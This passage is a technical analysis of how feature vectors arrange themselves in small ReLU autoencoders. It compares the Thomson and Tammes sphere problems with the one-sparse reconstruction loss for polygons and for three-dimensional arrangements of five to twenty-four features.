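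For N from m + 2 to 2m, the arrangements with zero one-sparse loss are exactly the Tammes solutions, because the largest possible minimum angle is 90 degrees. Rankin solved the Tammes problem for up to 2m points in 1955, and *Low frame coherence via zero-mean tensor embeddings* (2017) restates his bounds in terms of overlaps. Kuperberg, in *An extremum property characterizing the n-dimensional regular cross-polytope*, gives a short proof that m + 2 points on a sphere can't all be more than 90 degrees apart, a result he traces to Davenport and Hajós. It also follows from the group structure, because m + 2 directions with only negative overlaps would form one group that was too large. For N up to m + 1, the ReLU condition is looser than the Tammes condition. The only Tammes solution is the regular simplex, but perpendicular directions, where they fit, also have zero loss.

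Arrangements with equal ReLU energy can have different energies when the points are treated as charges. *Log-optimal (d+2)-configurations in d-dimensions* (Dragnev and Musin, 2019) proves that, for m + 2 points in m dimensions, every local minimum of the logarithmic energy consists of two perpendicular regular simplexes. The energy is lowest when the simplexes have as nearly equal numbers of points as possible, so the best arrangement of six points in four dimensions is two triangles. Cohn and Kumar compare the two-simplex arrangements under powers of 4 − d², where d is the distance between two points, and find that the most equal split also has the lowest energy for the second power. For sufficiently high powers, which make the energy steeper, an antipodal pair with a large simplex has the lowest energy because it has fewer perpendicular pairs of points (eight instead of nine for six points).

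The one-sparse loss at zero bias is zero for both, and for all the irregular versions. So if training with at most 2m very sparse features produces a regular shape, the cause must be something in the data or the training other than repulsion in this loss.

### Clearing every overlap

With more than 2m features, some overlaps must be positive. The bias can still remove all interference from single features if β is at least as large as the largest overlap, κ. Setting β = κ is then the cheapest way to do it, and the loss becomes

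H = 1 − u(1 − κ)²(2 + κ) + u²(1 − κ)³.

This is a quadratic in u, lowest at u = (2 + κ)/(2(1 − κ)). Substituting this value back gives

H = 1 − (1 − κ)(2 + κ)²/4 = κ²(3 + κ)/4.

When the largest overlap is 0.3, the best squared length is 1.64 and the loss is 0.074. The extra length partly makes up for what the bias subtracts from the signal.

The formula depends on the arrangement only through κ, and it increases with κ. So among networks with one shared length and one shared bias that suppresses every overlap, the arrangement with the lowest loss is the one whose largest overlap is smallest, which is the solution to the Tammes problem. The number of contacts (pairs at the smallest distance) doesn't affect the loss, nor does the position of a feature that has room to move. For the icosahedron, the loss drops from 0.5 at zero bias to 0.172, so the bias makes the even spread worthwhile.

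This result depends on all outputs sharing one bias. If each output had its own, a feature whose neighbours were all farther away could have a slightly weaker bias and a lower loss. The total loss would then depend on the distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour, so moving a feature within its spare room could change the loss.

Full clearing is also never the best choice of β when κ is positive. If β drops slightly below κ, the distortion of the feature's own output falls in proportion to the drop, while the interference that gets through grows with the cube of the drop. For a small enough drop, the reduction in distortion outweighs the added interference. So a network at its optimum lets a little interference through, and the loss is no longer exactly a Tammes criterion.

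### The price of the threshold

How far β stays below κ depends on how many neighbours a feature has. Suppose each feature has n neighbours at the same small overlap κ, and all its other overlaps are at most β. (Here n counts neighbours, not inputs.) Write S for the interference sum n(κ − β)³/κ. The best u gives

H = 1 − (1 − β)⁴(2 + β)²/(4[(1 − β)³ + S]).

Without S, this would be β²(3 + β)/4, as in full clearing. For small β and S, keeping only the largest terms,

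H ≈ ¾β² + n(κ − β)³/κ.

The term ¾β² is the price of the threshold, the damage that the bias does to the feature's own output. The other term is the interference that remains. Writing r = β/κ turns the sum into κ²[¾r² + n(1 − r)³], and setting its derivative to zero gives

(1 − r)² = r/(2n).

| Neighbours n | Best r = β/κ | H/κ² at the best r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
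| 5 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

In the same units, full clearing gives a loss of 0.75 for any n, and zero bias gives a loss of n. With one neighbour, a threshold at half the overlap is best, and full clearing gives more than twice the minimum loss. With a hundred neighbours, full clearing is only about 10% worse than the optimum. The gap narrows because all the neighbours share one bias, so the loss added by the threshold stays the same as n grows, while the interference it removes grows in proportion to n.

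The loss therefore depends on the number of contacts, although the Tammes criterion does not. Between two arrangements with the same largest overlap, the one with fewer contacts has the lower loss, and its loss can still be lower if its overlap is somewhat larger. At small overlaps, a feature with one neighbour has the same loss as a feature with five if its overlap is about 26% larger, since (0.31/0.50) × 1.26² is about 1. The effect shrinks as the number of contacts grows. Halving the number of neighbours from 100 to 50 offsets an overlap only 2% larger. The Tammes criterion is therefore a good approximation to the loss when each feature has many contacts, but it can rank arrangements differently when each has few.

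Pairs that aren't quite in contact also add to the loss if their overlap is above β. With r = 0.8, a pair at 95% of the largest overlap adds 44% as much as a pair in contact, and a pair at 80% adds nothing. The loss depends on a band of close pairs, and this band narrows as the number of contacts grows.

One can also ask which Riesz exponent matches the ReLU energy near a contact. For a small increase in overlap, the percentage rise in the two energies is the same when

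s = 2(1 − κ)[3/(κ − β) − 1/κ].

At κ = 0.3 this gives s ≈ 9 with zero bias and s ≈ 65 with β = 0.24, which is 80% of the overlap. Both exponents are far from the Thomson value of 1. The Coulomb exponent for 30 dimensions, 28, happens to lie between them. The comparison is only local, because no single exponent reproduces both the exactly zero energy at overlaps below β and the finite energy of two features in the same direction.

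### Interference from several active features

The pair energy describes inputs with one active feature. When several features are active, their false signals add before the ReLU acts, so the sum may exceed the threshold set by the bias even if each signal alone does not.

For example, let two features each have an overlap of 0.2 with a third, let β = 0.2, and let the squared length be 1.375, the best value for full clearing. Either feature alone produces no false signal in the third output. If both are active at full strength, that output is 1.375 × (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.275.

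Negative overlaps now cause error too, because one active feature reduces the output of another. Suppose two features of length 1 have overlap −c and are active at strengths x and y, with zero bias. The first feature's output is ReLU(x − cy), which is too small by the lesser of x and cy. If both strengths are always 1, the squared error is c². If they are uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared error is c²/3 − c³/6.

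This breaks the tie between the two arrangements of six features in four dimensions, since only negative overlaps contribute there. The two triangles have six pairs with c = 1/2. The other arrangement has one antipodal pair with c = 1 and six tetrahedron pairs with c = 1/3. Each pair produces two errors, so the totals over all pairs are:

| Strengths of the two active features | Two triangles | Tetrahedron and antipodal pair |
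|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The better arrangement depends on how strongly features fire, which neither the Thomson nor the Tammes problem takes into account. The antipodal pair loses both signals when they are equally strong, but when strengths are uniformly distributed, the weaker signal is often small, so losing it adds little error.

With many active features, interference behaves more like random noise. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes features that are either on or off and are stored in random directions. With k of them active in d dimensions, the interference on one output is typically about √(k/d). In 1,000 dimensions with 1,000 inactive features, the paper's formulas give a largest false signal of roughly 0.1 when one feature is active and 0.3 when ten are. A threshold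 just above the interference from one feature would therefore be far too low for ten. Trained directions aren't random, so these numbers are only a guide to how quickly the total interference grows as more features become active.

The growth doesn't depend on the directions being random. If features fire independently, the variance of the interference at an output before the ReLU is proportional to the sum of κ² over all the other features, so negative overlaps count as much as positive ones. The bias can offset the average interference but not its variance. Adding this up over all outputs gives the sum of |κ|ᵖ with p = 2. Chen, Gonzales and colleagues cite a proof by Benedetto and Fickus that this sum is smallest exactly when the squared overlaps of the stored directions with a given direction add up to the same total for every direction. The icosahedron satisfies that condition, but so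 does the octahedron with two features on every corner, which is about the worst possible packing of twelve features.

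## Two dimensions: exact losses and training runs for polygons

The Thomson and Tammes problems both give regular polygons in two dimensions, so the shape formed by a trained network's feature vectors can't show which problem is the better model. Neither problem determines how long the feature vectors are, how negative the biases are, or how many features the network stores. The ReLU loss determines all three, and the lengths and biases show how much interference gets through the ReLU.

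### Regular polygons as critical points

To find out which polygons suit a ReLU network, Chen and colleagues looked for critical points of the one-sparse loss, which are weights and biases at which the loss has zero slope in every direction. In a regular polygon whose features share one length and one bias, the loss has the same slope with respect to every angle between neighboring features. These angles must add up to 360 degrees, so widening one narrows others, and the equal slopes cancel. That leaves two polynomial equations in the length and the bias, which they solved numerically.

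Critical points are known for polygons with five to eight sides, and the square is also one, with length 1 and bias 0. When the number of features equals the number of sides, the larger polygons are local minima, and any small change other than rotating the whole figure raises the loss. So the regular pentagon, which the general theorems don't cover, is locally optimal for a ReLU network with five features, though this doesn't rule out a better arrangement.

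### How much interference the pentagon lets through

For the pentagon, Chen and colleagues give a length of 1.17046 and a bias of −0.28230. The squared length u is 1.370, and the relative threshold β is 0.28230/1.370 = 0.206. Each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an overlap κ of 0.309, and two more features at 144 degrees, whose negative overlaps add no loss when only one feature is active. A threshold of 0.206 removes all interference between features more than about 78 degrees apart, but only part of the interference between neighbours.

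The cost of this choice can be calculated from the loss per feature, which for two neighbours at overlap κ is

H = 1 − u(1 − β)²(2 + β) + u²[(1 − β)³ + 2(κ − β)³/κ].

With zero bias this becomes 1 − 2u + 1.191u², which is lowest at u = 0.840, where H = 0.160. With full clearing (β = κ), the best H is κ²(3 + κ)/4 = 0.0955 × 3.309/4 = 0.079, at u = 1.671. The values of Chen and colleagues give

H = 1 − 1.9050 + 0.9525 = 0.0475.

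Five times this is 0.237, which agrees with the total of 0.23738 that they list for the pentagon.

As a further check, setting the slopes of H in u and in β to zero gives two expressions for u:

u = (1 − β)²(2 + β) / (2[(1 − β)³ + 2(κ − β)³/κ])

u = (1 − β²) / [(1 − β)² + 2(κ − β)²/κ]

At β = 0.206 both come to 1.370.

The optimum has 40% less loss than full clearing and 70% less than zero bias. Most of the remaining loss, 0.034 of 0.0475, comes from distortion of the feature's own output. Interference, meaning the false signals in the two neighbours' outputs, contributes 0.013. A feature active below 0.206 produces no output, and one at full strength comes out slightly too high, at 1.088. The neighbours' outputs stay at zero until the feature passes 0.667, then rise to at most 0.141.

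Elhage and colleagues explain the lengths of their trained pentagons as compensation for the bias, and this compensation accounts for most of the extra length. Restoring only the full-strength output to 1 would take a squared length of 1/(1 − β) = 1.26. The optimum is higher, at 1.37, because the additional length also raises the outputs of weaker features, which the bias reduces the most.

The same calculation works for the larger polygons. The lengths and biases in this table come from Chen and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from the loss formula.

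| Sides | Neighbour overlap κ | Length | Bias | Threshold β | H, zero bias | H, full clearing | H, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.309 | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.079 | 0.0475 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.354 | 0.333 | 0.219 | 0.145 |
| 7 | 0.623 | 1.448 | −0.967 | 0.461 | 0.437 | 0.352 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.707 | 1.550 | −1.291 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.347 |

In the hexagon, the threshold exceeds the overlap between features more than about 69 degrees apart, but neighbours are only 60 degrees apart. In all four polygons, the threshold is between two thirds and about three quarters of the overlap between neighbours. The approximation for small overlaps gave 61% for two neighbours, so it somewhat underestimates the threshold at the large overlaps that are unavoidable in two dimensions.

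A trained polygon's length and bias give information that its outline does not. A pentagon that cleared all its interference, as the packing argument requires, would have length 1.293 and bias −0.516. One with zero bias, as in the Thomson comparison, would have length 0.916. The actual optimum lies between the two, with a little over half the bias needed for full clearing. At this optimum, the pair energy near the neighbour angle rises about as steeply as a Riesz energy with exponent 36 (19 for the hexagon). The Coulomb exponent in a plane is zero, so the local repulsion is much closer to that of hard caps than to that of charges.

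### Nine sides and more

Chen and colleagues conjecture that a regular polygon with more than eight sides is a critical point only if its number of sides is a multiple of four. They found no solution to their two equations for any number of sides from 9 to 203 that isn't a multiple of four. For multiples of four, they plotted the equations for up to 204 sides and always saw a solution.

But their equations assume that the bias does not completely cancel any positive overlap. This assumption is harmless for polygons with up to eight sides, where only adjacent features have positive overlaps. In a regular nonagon, second neighbours are 80 degrees apart and overlap by 0.174. A network's bias could cancel that overlap completely while cancelling only part of the 0.766 overlap between nearest neighbours.

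If the second neighbours are cleared, only two overlaps per feature contribute, and the two expressions for u above apply with κ = 0.766. Both give u = 2.62 at β = 0.590. This value of β is well above 0.174, so the second neighbours are cleared, and the symmetry argument about the angles still holds. The regular nonagon is therefore a critical point, with H = 0.430. This result comes from calculation rather than training, and it doesn't establish whether the nonagon is a local minimum. The conjecture can hold only for polygons in which every positive overlap leaks through.

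### How many features are worth storing

A network can leave a feature out, at a cost of 1 on the scale of H if that feature's output stays at zero. The totals for whole polygons then show how many features are worth storing:

| Features stored | Total H for the stored features | Added by the last feature |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 6 | 0.867 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 1.749 | 0.881 |
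| 8 | 2.773 | 1.024 |

Adding an eighth feature to the polygon raises the total loss by more than 1, which is the loss from leaving it out. With eight features, a regular heptagon that leaves one out has a total loss of 2.749, slightly below the octagon's 2.773. The network can also give the missing feature a small positive bias, so that it always outputs the feature's average value. This lowers the loss for that feature from 1 to 0.906 and widens the gap. So although the octagon is a local minimum and solves both sphere problems for eight points, it doesn't have the lowest loss in two dimensions. This comparison covers only regular polygons, and an irregular arrangement might do better still.

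### Six features: sampling and training

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments with six features in two dimensions. Their loss is the total H divided by three times the number of features. A pentagon with one feature left out has a loss of (0.23738 + 1)/18 = 0.06874. The hexagon's loss is 0.86746/18 = 0.04819, about 30% lower. If the left-out feature has a positive bias, the pentagon's loss falls to 0.06180.

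Their first experiment sampled networks from a Bayesian posterior instead of training them. This posterior is a probability distribution over all weights and biases that favours networks with a low loss on a dataset of n inputs. With few inputs, it also favours arrangements that have many nearby networks with almost the same loss. The pentagon has more of these because the sixth feature's two weights and one bias are largely free, whereas the hexagon constrains all three. So the pentagon should dominate when n is small, and the hexagon when n is large enough for its lower loss to outweigh this advantage.

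The formula they used compares the two arrangements by their loss, a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient (7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon), and the preference of the prior for small weights. The hexagon takes over when

0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.7535,

which gives n = 601. For each dataset size, Chen and colleagues drew samples for ten datasets and sorted them by the number of corners and positive biases. The most common arrangement changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 inputs.

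The agreement is good, but it depends on the constant 2.7535, which comes from the prior. Without that constant, the same equation gives about 445. Chen and colleagues say that such constants aren't well understood. They also warn against reading much into their results below 400 inputs, where many samples don't resemble any of the known critical points.

Their second experiment trained networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of data. They started 400 runs from networks sampled at n = 100 and trained each on 1,000 inputs. The loss typically stayed on a plateau for a long time, then dropped suddenly to another. The plateaus matched the losses of the 18 families of critical points they had catalogued for six features: the hexagon, two kinds of pentagon, and fifteen kinds of square, which differ in how many features have positive biases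 or biases so negative that their outputs never respond. Neubauer and Assis later reproduced this work, then extended the experiments to less sparse data.

Chen and colleagues started another set of runs near squares, and some of these networks moved from a square to a pentagon. None moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though 1,000 inputs are more than enough for the hexagon to dominate the posterior. They suggest that this step may be very unlikely.

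The loss formula shows why it would be. If the sixth feature has a very short vector and a negative bias, its output stays at zero whichever feature is active. When the sixth feature is active, its signal is too weak to pass the other outputs' thresholds. No training input then gives a gradient that would lengthen its vector, so SGD doesn't lengthen it. If its bias is positive instead, the pentagon is a local minimum, and the network would have to pass through higher losses to leave it.

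This may also explain why Elhage and colleagues remark that models will not embed six independent features as a hexagon. For very sparse features, the hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, so the remark can't be true of the best solution there. It could still be true of the solutions that training reaches, or of denser data, where several features are often active together.

### Vectors that can move without changing the loss

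Several of the critical points that Chen and colleagues catalogued have irregular versions with exactly the same loss. In a pentagon with a sixth feature left out, that feature's vector can be nonzero and point in any direction, as long as it is too short to push any output past its threshold. Chen and colleagues' informal guide allows lengths up to the square root of the smaller bias, which can reach 0.53. The loss formula gives a tighter limit. A pentagon vector has length 1.170 and its output has a bias of −0.282, so the extra vector is safe in every direction only up to a length of 0.282/1.170 = 0.241, assuming its own bias is at least as negative. At length 0.5 and parallel to a pentagon vector, it would produce a dot product of 0.585 and a false signal.

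The squares have less tolerance because their working features have zero bias, so any positive overlap with one causes interference. The vector of a feature whose output never responds can still move, as long as it stays at least 90 degrees from the working features.

The extra vector in the pentagon can move freely until it reaches a threshold, like a loose cap in a packing, but the five stored features have no such freedom. The analogy is limited because a loose cap is a full member of its packing, while the extra vector belongs to a feature that the network fails to reconstruct, so its freedom does not benefit the network.

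When fewer features are stored, their directions are not always fixed. At zero bias, one of three features can rotate between the other two without increasing the loss, as long as every pair stays at least 90 degrees apart.

### One feature made sparser

All these results assume that every feature is equally common. Elhage and colleagues tested unequal frequencies by training networks with five features in two dimensions. They kept four features active 5% of the time and varied how often the fifth was active. The four moved away from the fifth when it was more common than they were, and closer to it when it was rarer. Once the fifth was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly from a distorted pentagon to two antipodal pairs, with the fifth feature left out.

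Elhage and colleagues plotted the losses of the two arrangements and found that the curves crossed at this point. The jump therefore occurs when one arrangement's loss falls below the other's, much like the jump from bipyramid to pyramid for five charges on an ordinary sphere.

The one-sparse loss gives a rough estimate of the crossing. Suppose the fifth feature is active q times as often as each of the others. A regular pentagon then has a loss proportional to 0.0475(4 + q), and two antipodal pairs have a loss proportional to q, since only the fifth feature is lost. These are equal at q = 0.2. Letting the pentagon distort would lower its loss and delay the crossing further, but the trained networks switched much earlier.

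Inputs with several active features are a likely reason. At this density, inputs with two active features are about a tenth as common as inputs with one, and they affect the pentagon more. Only two of the six pairs interfere in the square, but all ten do in the pentagon. There, the overlaps of −0.809 between features that aren't neighbours add to the loss when both features are active. So even with five features each active only 5% of the time, the one-sparse loss can be off by a factor of two in predicting which arrangement wins.

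Elhage and colleagues also warn that gradient descent is much harder in two dimensions than in three and often ends in a suboptimal arrangement. They fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. Their pentagons and squares are therefore good evidence about which arrangements have low loss, but a single run may well end in a different arrangement.

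## Three dimensions: the loss of known Thomson and Tammes arrangements

Three hidden dimensions can store six features as three perpendicular antipodal pairs, with no interference when features fire one at a time. With seven or more features, at least two must have a positive overlap. The Thomson and Tammes problems then mostly have different solutions, and the loss formula shows which has the lower loss in a ReLU network.

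### Known solutions for 4 to 24 points

Mathematicians have proved more Tammes solutions than Thomson solutions. *Iterated dynamic neighborhood search for packing equal circles on a sphere* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2022) lists Tammes proofs for up to 14 points and for 24. *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* (Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) lists Thomson proofs for two to six points and for 12, and adds a proof for eight. *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson* (Shen, 2026) adds a proof for seven.

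Both new proofs rely on computers. Kryvonos and colleagues report that the main ideas of their proof came from the language model GPT-6 Astra, and they then checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line. Shen first shows that any arrangement with no more energy than the expected solution must lie in one region around that solution, and then that the energy within this region rises in every direction except rotation. Anyone can rerun the checks behind the second step, but Shen is more cautious about some of the checks behind the first. There is little doubt about the answer itself, because Kuznetsov and Sahinidis had already certified the same arrangement to within numerical tolerance.

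The other Thomson entries below come from numerical searches. *Some spherical codes in S2 and their algebraic numbers* (2020) gives the lowest-energy arrangements for up to 65 points. For much larger numbers of points, *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles* (2026) still reports improvements on earlier solutions. Each cell gives the smallest angle between any two points.

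| N | Thomson arrangement | Tammes arrangement | Proofs | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Regular tetrahedron, 109.47° | Regular tetrahedron, 109.47° | Both | Yes |
| 5 | Triangular bipyramid, 90° | Two poles and three equatorial points at least 90° apart, 90° | Both | Thomson's is one of many Tammes solutions |
| 6 | Octahedron, 90° | Octahedron, 90° | Both | Yes |
| 7 | Pentagonal bipyramid, 72° | Layers of one, three and three points, 77.87° | Both | No |
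| 8 | Square antiprism, 71.69° | Flatter square antiprism, 74.86° | Both | Same type, different height |
| 9 | Triangular prism with a point outside each side face, 69.19° | Same type, 70.53° | Tammes only | Same type, different proportions |
| 10 | Square antiprism with two poles, 65.00° | No standard name, 66.15° | Tammes only | No |
| 11 | Icosahedron with two neighbouring corners merged, 58.54° | Icosahedron with one corner missing, 63.43° | Tammes only | No |
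| 12 | Icosahedron, 63.43° | Icosahedron, 63.43° | Both | Yes |
| 13 | No standard name, 52.32° | No standard name, 57.14° | Tammes only | No |
| 14 | Hexagonal antiprism with two poles, 52.87° | No standard name, 55.67° | Tammes only | No |
| 24 | Snub cube with unequal edges, 42.07° | Regular snub cube, 43.69° | Tammes only | Same type, different proportions |

The two models predict the same arrangements for four, six and twelve features, so these cases can't distinguish them. Seven features provide the best test in the table, because the models' smallest angles differ by almost six degrees. For eight, both models predict a square antiprism (two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees relative to the other), but with different heights, so one has to measure the height to tell them apart.

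One method of searching for Tammes solutions closely resembles the ReLU loss. Lai and colleagues choose a distance D and minimise the sum over all pairs of points of a squared ReLU, max(0, D − d)², where d is the distance between the two points. A pair farther apart than D adds nothing to the sum, just as a pair with overlap below the relative threshold β adds no interference. The algorithm then raises D as long as it can still bring the sum to zero. Training has no such rule, and some interference remains at the minimum of the loss.

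### Seven features

The Thomson arrangement of seven points has five points evenly spaced around the equator and one at each pole. The Tammes arrangement has one point at the top, an upper ring of three, and a lower ring of three turned 60 degrees from the upper one. The results below are calculated from the one-sparse loss of Chen and colleagues, not obtained by training.

The Tammes overlap κ follows from three conditions. The upper ring touches the top point, so its points lie at an angle whose cosine is κ. If the lower ring lies at angle φ from the top, its points have overlap (3cos²φ − 1)/2 with one another. Setting this equal to κ gives

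cos²φ = (1 + 2κ)/3.

Each upper point also touches two lower ones, which requires

κ = κ cos φ + ½√(1 − κ²) sin φ.

With cos φ negative, the solution is κ = 0.2101. This gives cos φ = −0.688 and sin φ = 0.726, so the right-hand side is −0.1446 + 0.3547 = 0.2101, which matches κ.

The top point has three contacts, the two rings have six between them, and the lower ring has three within it, for a total of twelve. The other nine pairs have negative overlaps and add nothing to the one-sparse loss. Each contact counts once for each of its two features, so a feature has 24/7 ≈ 3.43 neighbours on average.

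**Zero bias.** In the bipyramid, the poles are opposite each other and perpendicular to the ring. With length 1 they have no loss, and the ring is a regular pentagon, whose five features have a total loss of 0.802. For the Tammes arrangement with one shared squared length u,

H = 1 − 2u + u²(1 + 3.43 × 0.0442).

The Tammes arrangement's minimum loss per feature is 1 − 1/1.1514 = 0.1315, which gives a total of 0.920 for seven features. Fitting each feature's length separately lowers the total only to 0.918. So at zero bias, the Thomson arrangement has about 13% less loss than the Tammes arrangement.

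**Fitted biases.** The poles of the bipyramid still have no loss, so its total is the pentagon's 0.237. For the Tammes arrangement with one shared length and bias, the loss per feature is

H = 1 − u(1 − β)²(2 + β) + u²[(1 − β)³ + 3.43(κ − β)³/κ].

The minimum is at β = 0.1522 and u = 1.2627. There (1 − β)²(2 + β) is 1.5469, (1 − β)³ is 0.6094, and the interference term in the brackets is 0.0032. This gives

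H = 1 − 1.95332 + 0.97666 = 0.02334,

and the total for seven features is 0.163. The Tammes arrangement now has about 31% less loss than the bipyramid.

| Total H for seven features | Pentagonal bipyramid | Tammes arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero bias | 0.802 | 0.920 |
| Full clearing | 0.395 | 0.248 |
| Best bias | 0.237 | 0.163 |

The order changes because the bipyramid has fewer close pairs than the Tammes arrangement, but they are closer. At unit length and zero bias, its ten interference terms of 0.309² = 0.0955 add up to 0.955, while the 24 terms of 0.0442 in the Tammes arrangement add up to 1.060. A negative bias removes a larger share of each small term than of each large one. If the five ring features and all seven Tammes features have the same relative threshold, and each arrangement has its best length, the two totals are equal at a threshold of about 0.03 and the order reverses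 above it. The best thresholds are far higher, at 0.206 for the ring and 0.152 for the Tammes arrangement.

The two shapes differ much less in Thomson energy. The energy is 14.453 for the bipyramid and 14.510 for the Tammes arrangement, a difference of 0.4%.

The Tammes arrangement isn't the lowest-loss arrangement of seven features, though. All twelve contacts have the same overlap, so with a shared length and bias the ReLU energy pushes equally hard across each of them. These pushes don't balance, because the six contacts between the rings push the upper ring towards the top more strongly than its three contacts with the top point push it back. Moving the upper ring up by 0.7 degrees and the lower ring up by 0.6 degrees changes the overlaps to 0.222 with the top point, 0.206 between the rings and 0.195 within the lower ring. With the threshold left at 0.1522 and the length refitted, the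 total loss falls to 0.161. Separate lengths and biases, or an arrangement outside this family, could lower it further.

The calculation therefore gives an upper bound on the lowest loss for seven features and shows that the bipyramid isn't optimal once the biases can adjust. Some training runs might still stay at the bipyramid.

### Eight features

Eight points in a square antiprism have one adjustable quantity, the height of the squares. On a sphere of radius 1, let c be the squared height of each square above or below the equator. Raising c moves the squares apart and makes each of them smaller. In the formulas of Kryvonos and colleagues, each point has

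- two neighbours in its own square, at overlap c
- one diagonal partner in its own square, at overlap 2c − 1
- two near points in the other square, at overlap 0.7071 − 1.7071c
- two far points in the other square, at overlap −0.7071 − 0.2929c

Near the relevant heights, each point has positive overlaps only with its neighbours in the same square and the near points in the other square. The Tammes solution makes these two overlaps equal, which gives c = 0.7071/2.7071 = 0.2612.

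Kryvonos and colleagues prove that c is 0.3141 for the Thomson solution and 0.3188 for the logarithmic energy solution. They also have a computer-assisted proof, not yet fully checked in Lean, that an antiprism has the lowest energy at every Riesz exponent from zero upwards. The best arrangement of eight points therefore doesn't jump to a different shape, as the best arrangement of five points does when it changes from a bipyramid to a pyramid. The antiprism's height changes gradually from its Thomson value to its Tammes value.

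The ReLU loss also has a preferred height. The simplified loss that Elhage and colleagues used, with every active feature at full strength, gives the shortest calculation. At unit length, the interference per feature is

2(c − β)² + 2(0.7071 − 1.7071c − β)².

Setting its slope in c to zero gives

c − β = 1.7071(0.7071 − 1.7071c − β),

and therefore

c = (1.2071 − 0.7071β)/3.9142.

At zero bias, c is 0.308, slightly below the Thomson value. As β grows, c falls, reaching the Tammes value of 0.261 when β equals the overlap and the bias removes all the interference. The zero-bias height matches that for a Riesz energy with exponent s of about 2.3, found by solving the height equation of Kryvonos and colleagues for s. So for eight features and no bias, the Thomson energy predicts the shape quite well, although it is a very different function from the ReLU interference.

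For a network with a fitted bias, the strengths should vary between 0 and 1, so the pair energy is (κ − β)³/κ. Minimising the loss over height, length and bias together gives β = 0.195, u = 1.352 and c = 0.269. This height is about one seventh of the way from the Tammes value to the Thomson value and matches a Riesz exponent of about 38.

| Arrangement | Squared height c | Total H, zero bias | Total H, best shared bias |
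|---|---|---|---|
| Antiprism, Thomson height | 0.314 | 1.629 | 0.394 |
| Antiprism, best height with fitted bias | 0.269 | 1.690 | 0.305 |
| Antiprism, Tammes height | 0.261 | 1.715 | 0.308 |
| Cube | 0.333 | 2.000 | 0.498 |

At the Tammes height the loss is about 1% above the best antiprism's, while at the Thomson height it is 29% above. The best height differs slightly from the Tammes height because the forces must balance. For any energy that depends only on positive overlaps, balance requires neighbours within a square to repel each other 1.707 times as strongly as neighbours in opposite squares. Kryvonos and colleagues find the same ratio in their analysis of the sixteen Tammes contacts. At the Tammes height, all the positive overlaps are equal, so the ReLU forces are also equal and don't balance. The squares therefore move slightly apart, which increases the overlaps within each square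 and reduces those between them.

The cube is a useful comparison because it is more familiar than the antiprism and has four antipodal pairs. Each corner has three neighbours at overlap 1/3, so the cube's best loss at zero bias is 1 − 1/(1 + 3/9) = 0.25 per feature, or 2 in total. Storing six features as an octahedron and ignoring the other two would give the same total. Even with a fitted bias, the cube's loss is 63% higher than the best antiprism's. The cube solves neither the Thomson nor the Tammes problem for eight points, so a trained network that formed one would be evidence against both models.

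The antiprism, which Elhage and colleagues also saw in training, might not be the best arrangement for a ReLU. Kryvonos and colleagues disproved a conjecture that some antiprism minimises every completely monotone energy of eight points. Their counterexample adds a very weak, almost linear repulsion to an inverse power with exponent 10,000. Raising two opposite corners of one square and lowering the other two reduces this energy for every antiprism.

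Their formula for the effect of this deformation also applies to the ReLU energy. It gives a positive curvature at c = 0.308 with zero bias and at c = 0.269 with the fitted bias, so a small deformation of this kind raises the loss if the lengths and biases stay fixed. Many other possible ways of improving the antiprism remain unchecked.

### Eleven and twelve features

For twelve points, the icosahedron solves both the Thomson and Tammes problems. At zero bias, its loss is no lower than that of storing six features and ignoring the other six. With the best shared bias, which has a relative threshold of 0.366, its loss is 0.133 per feature and 1.60 in total. A network that left out six features and gave their outputs the best constant value would have a total loss of about 5.6. The bias therefore strongly affects how many features are worth storing. In two dimensions, by contrast, a regular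 octagon has a higher loss than a heptagon with one feature left out.

For eleven points, the Tammes solution is the icosahedron with one corner missing. It has 25 contacts, or an average of 4.55 neighbours per feature, and its total with the best shared bias is 1.44. Adding a twelfth feature in the gap raises the total by only 0.15, because it fits without pushing the others closer together.

If only eleven features exist, the five points around the gap move towards its centre under the ReLU loss, as charges do. If all five move by the same small angle, their ten overlaps with the ring below each fall by 0.724 times the angle (in radians), while the five overlaps among themselves each rise by 0.553 times the angle. All fifteen overlaps started equal, so the total interference falls. This calculation doesn't show how far the points move. A strict Tammes criterion doesn't favour the move,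 because it brings the five points closer together.

### Five features

For five features, the triangular bipyramid (the Thomson solution), the square pyramid with its base through the centre of the sphere, and all the other Tammes solutions have zero one-sparse loss. Their losses can differ only on inputs with several active features.

When two features with overlap −a are active at uniformly distributed strengths, the average squared error in each output is a²/3 − a³/6, as before. This is 1/6 for opposite features, 1/16 for features 120 degrees apart, and 0 for perpendicular features.

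The bipyramid has one antipodal pair and three pairs at 120 degrees. Counting each pair in both directions, its total is

2 × 1/6 + 6 × 1/16 = 0.708.

The square pyramid has two antipodal pairs, and all its other pairs are perpendicular, so its total is

4 × 1/6 = 0.667.

The pyramid has the lower error, but the bipyramid is still a local minimum among the arrangements with zero one-sparse loss. To go from the bipyramid to the pyramid, one equatorial gap has to widen from 120 to 180 degrees while the other two shrink to 90. Along the way, the total error rises by only about 0.00008 from the bipyramid's 0.708, peaking near gaps of 125, 117.5 and 117.5 degrees, and then falls to the pyramid's 0.667.

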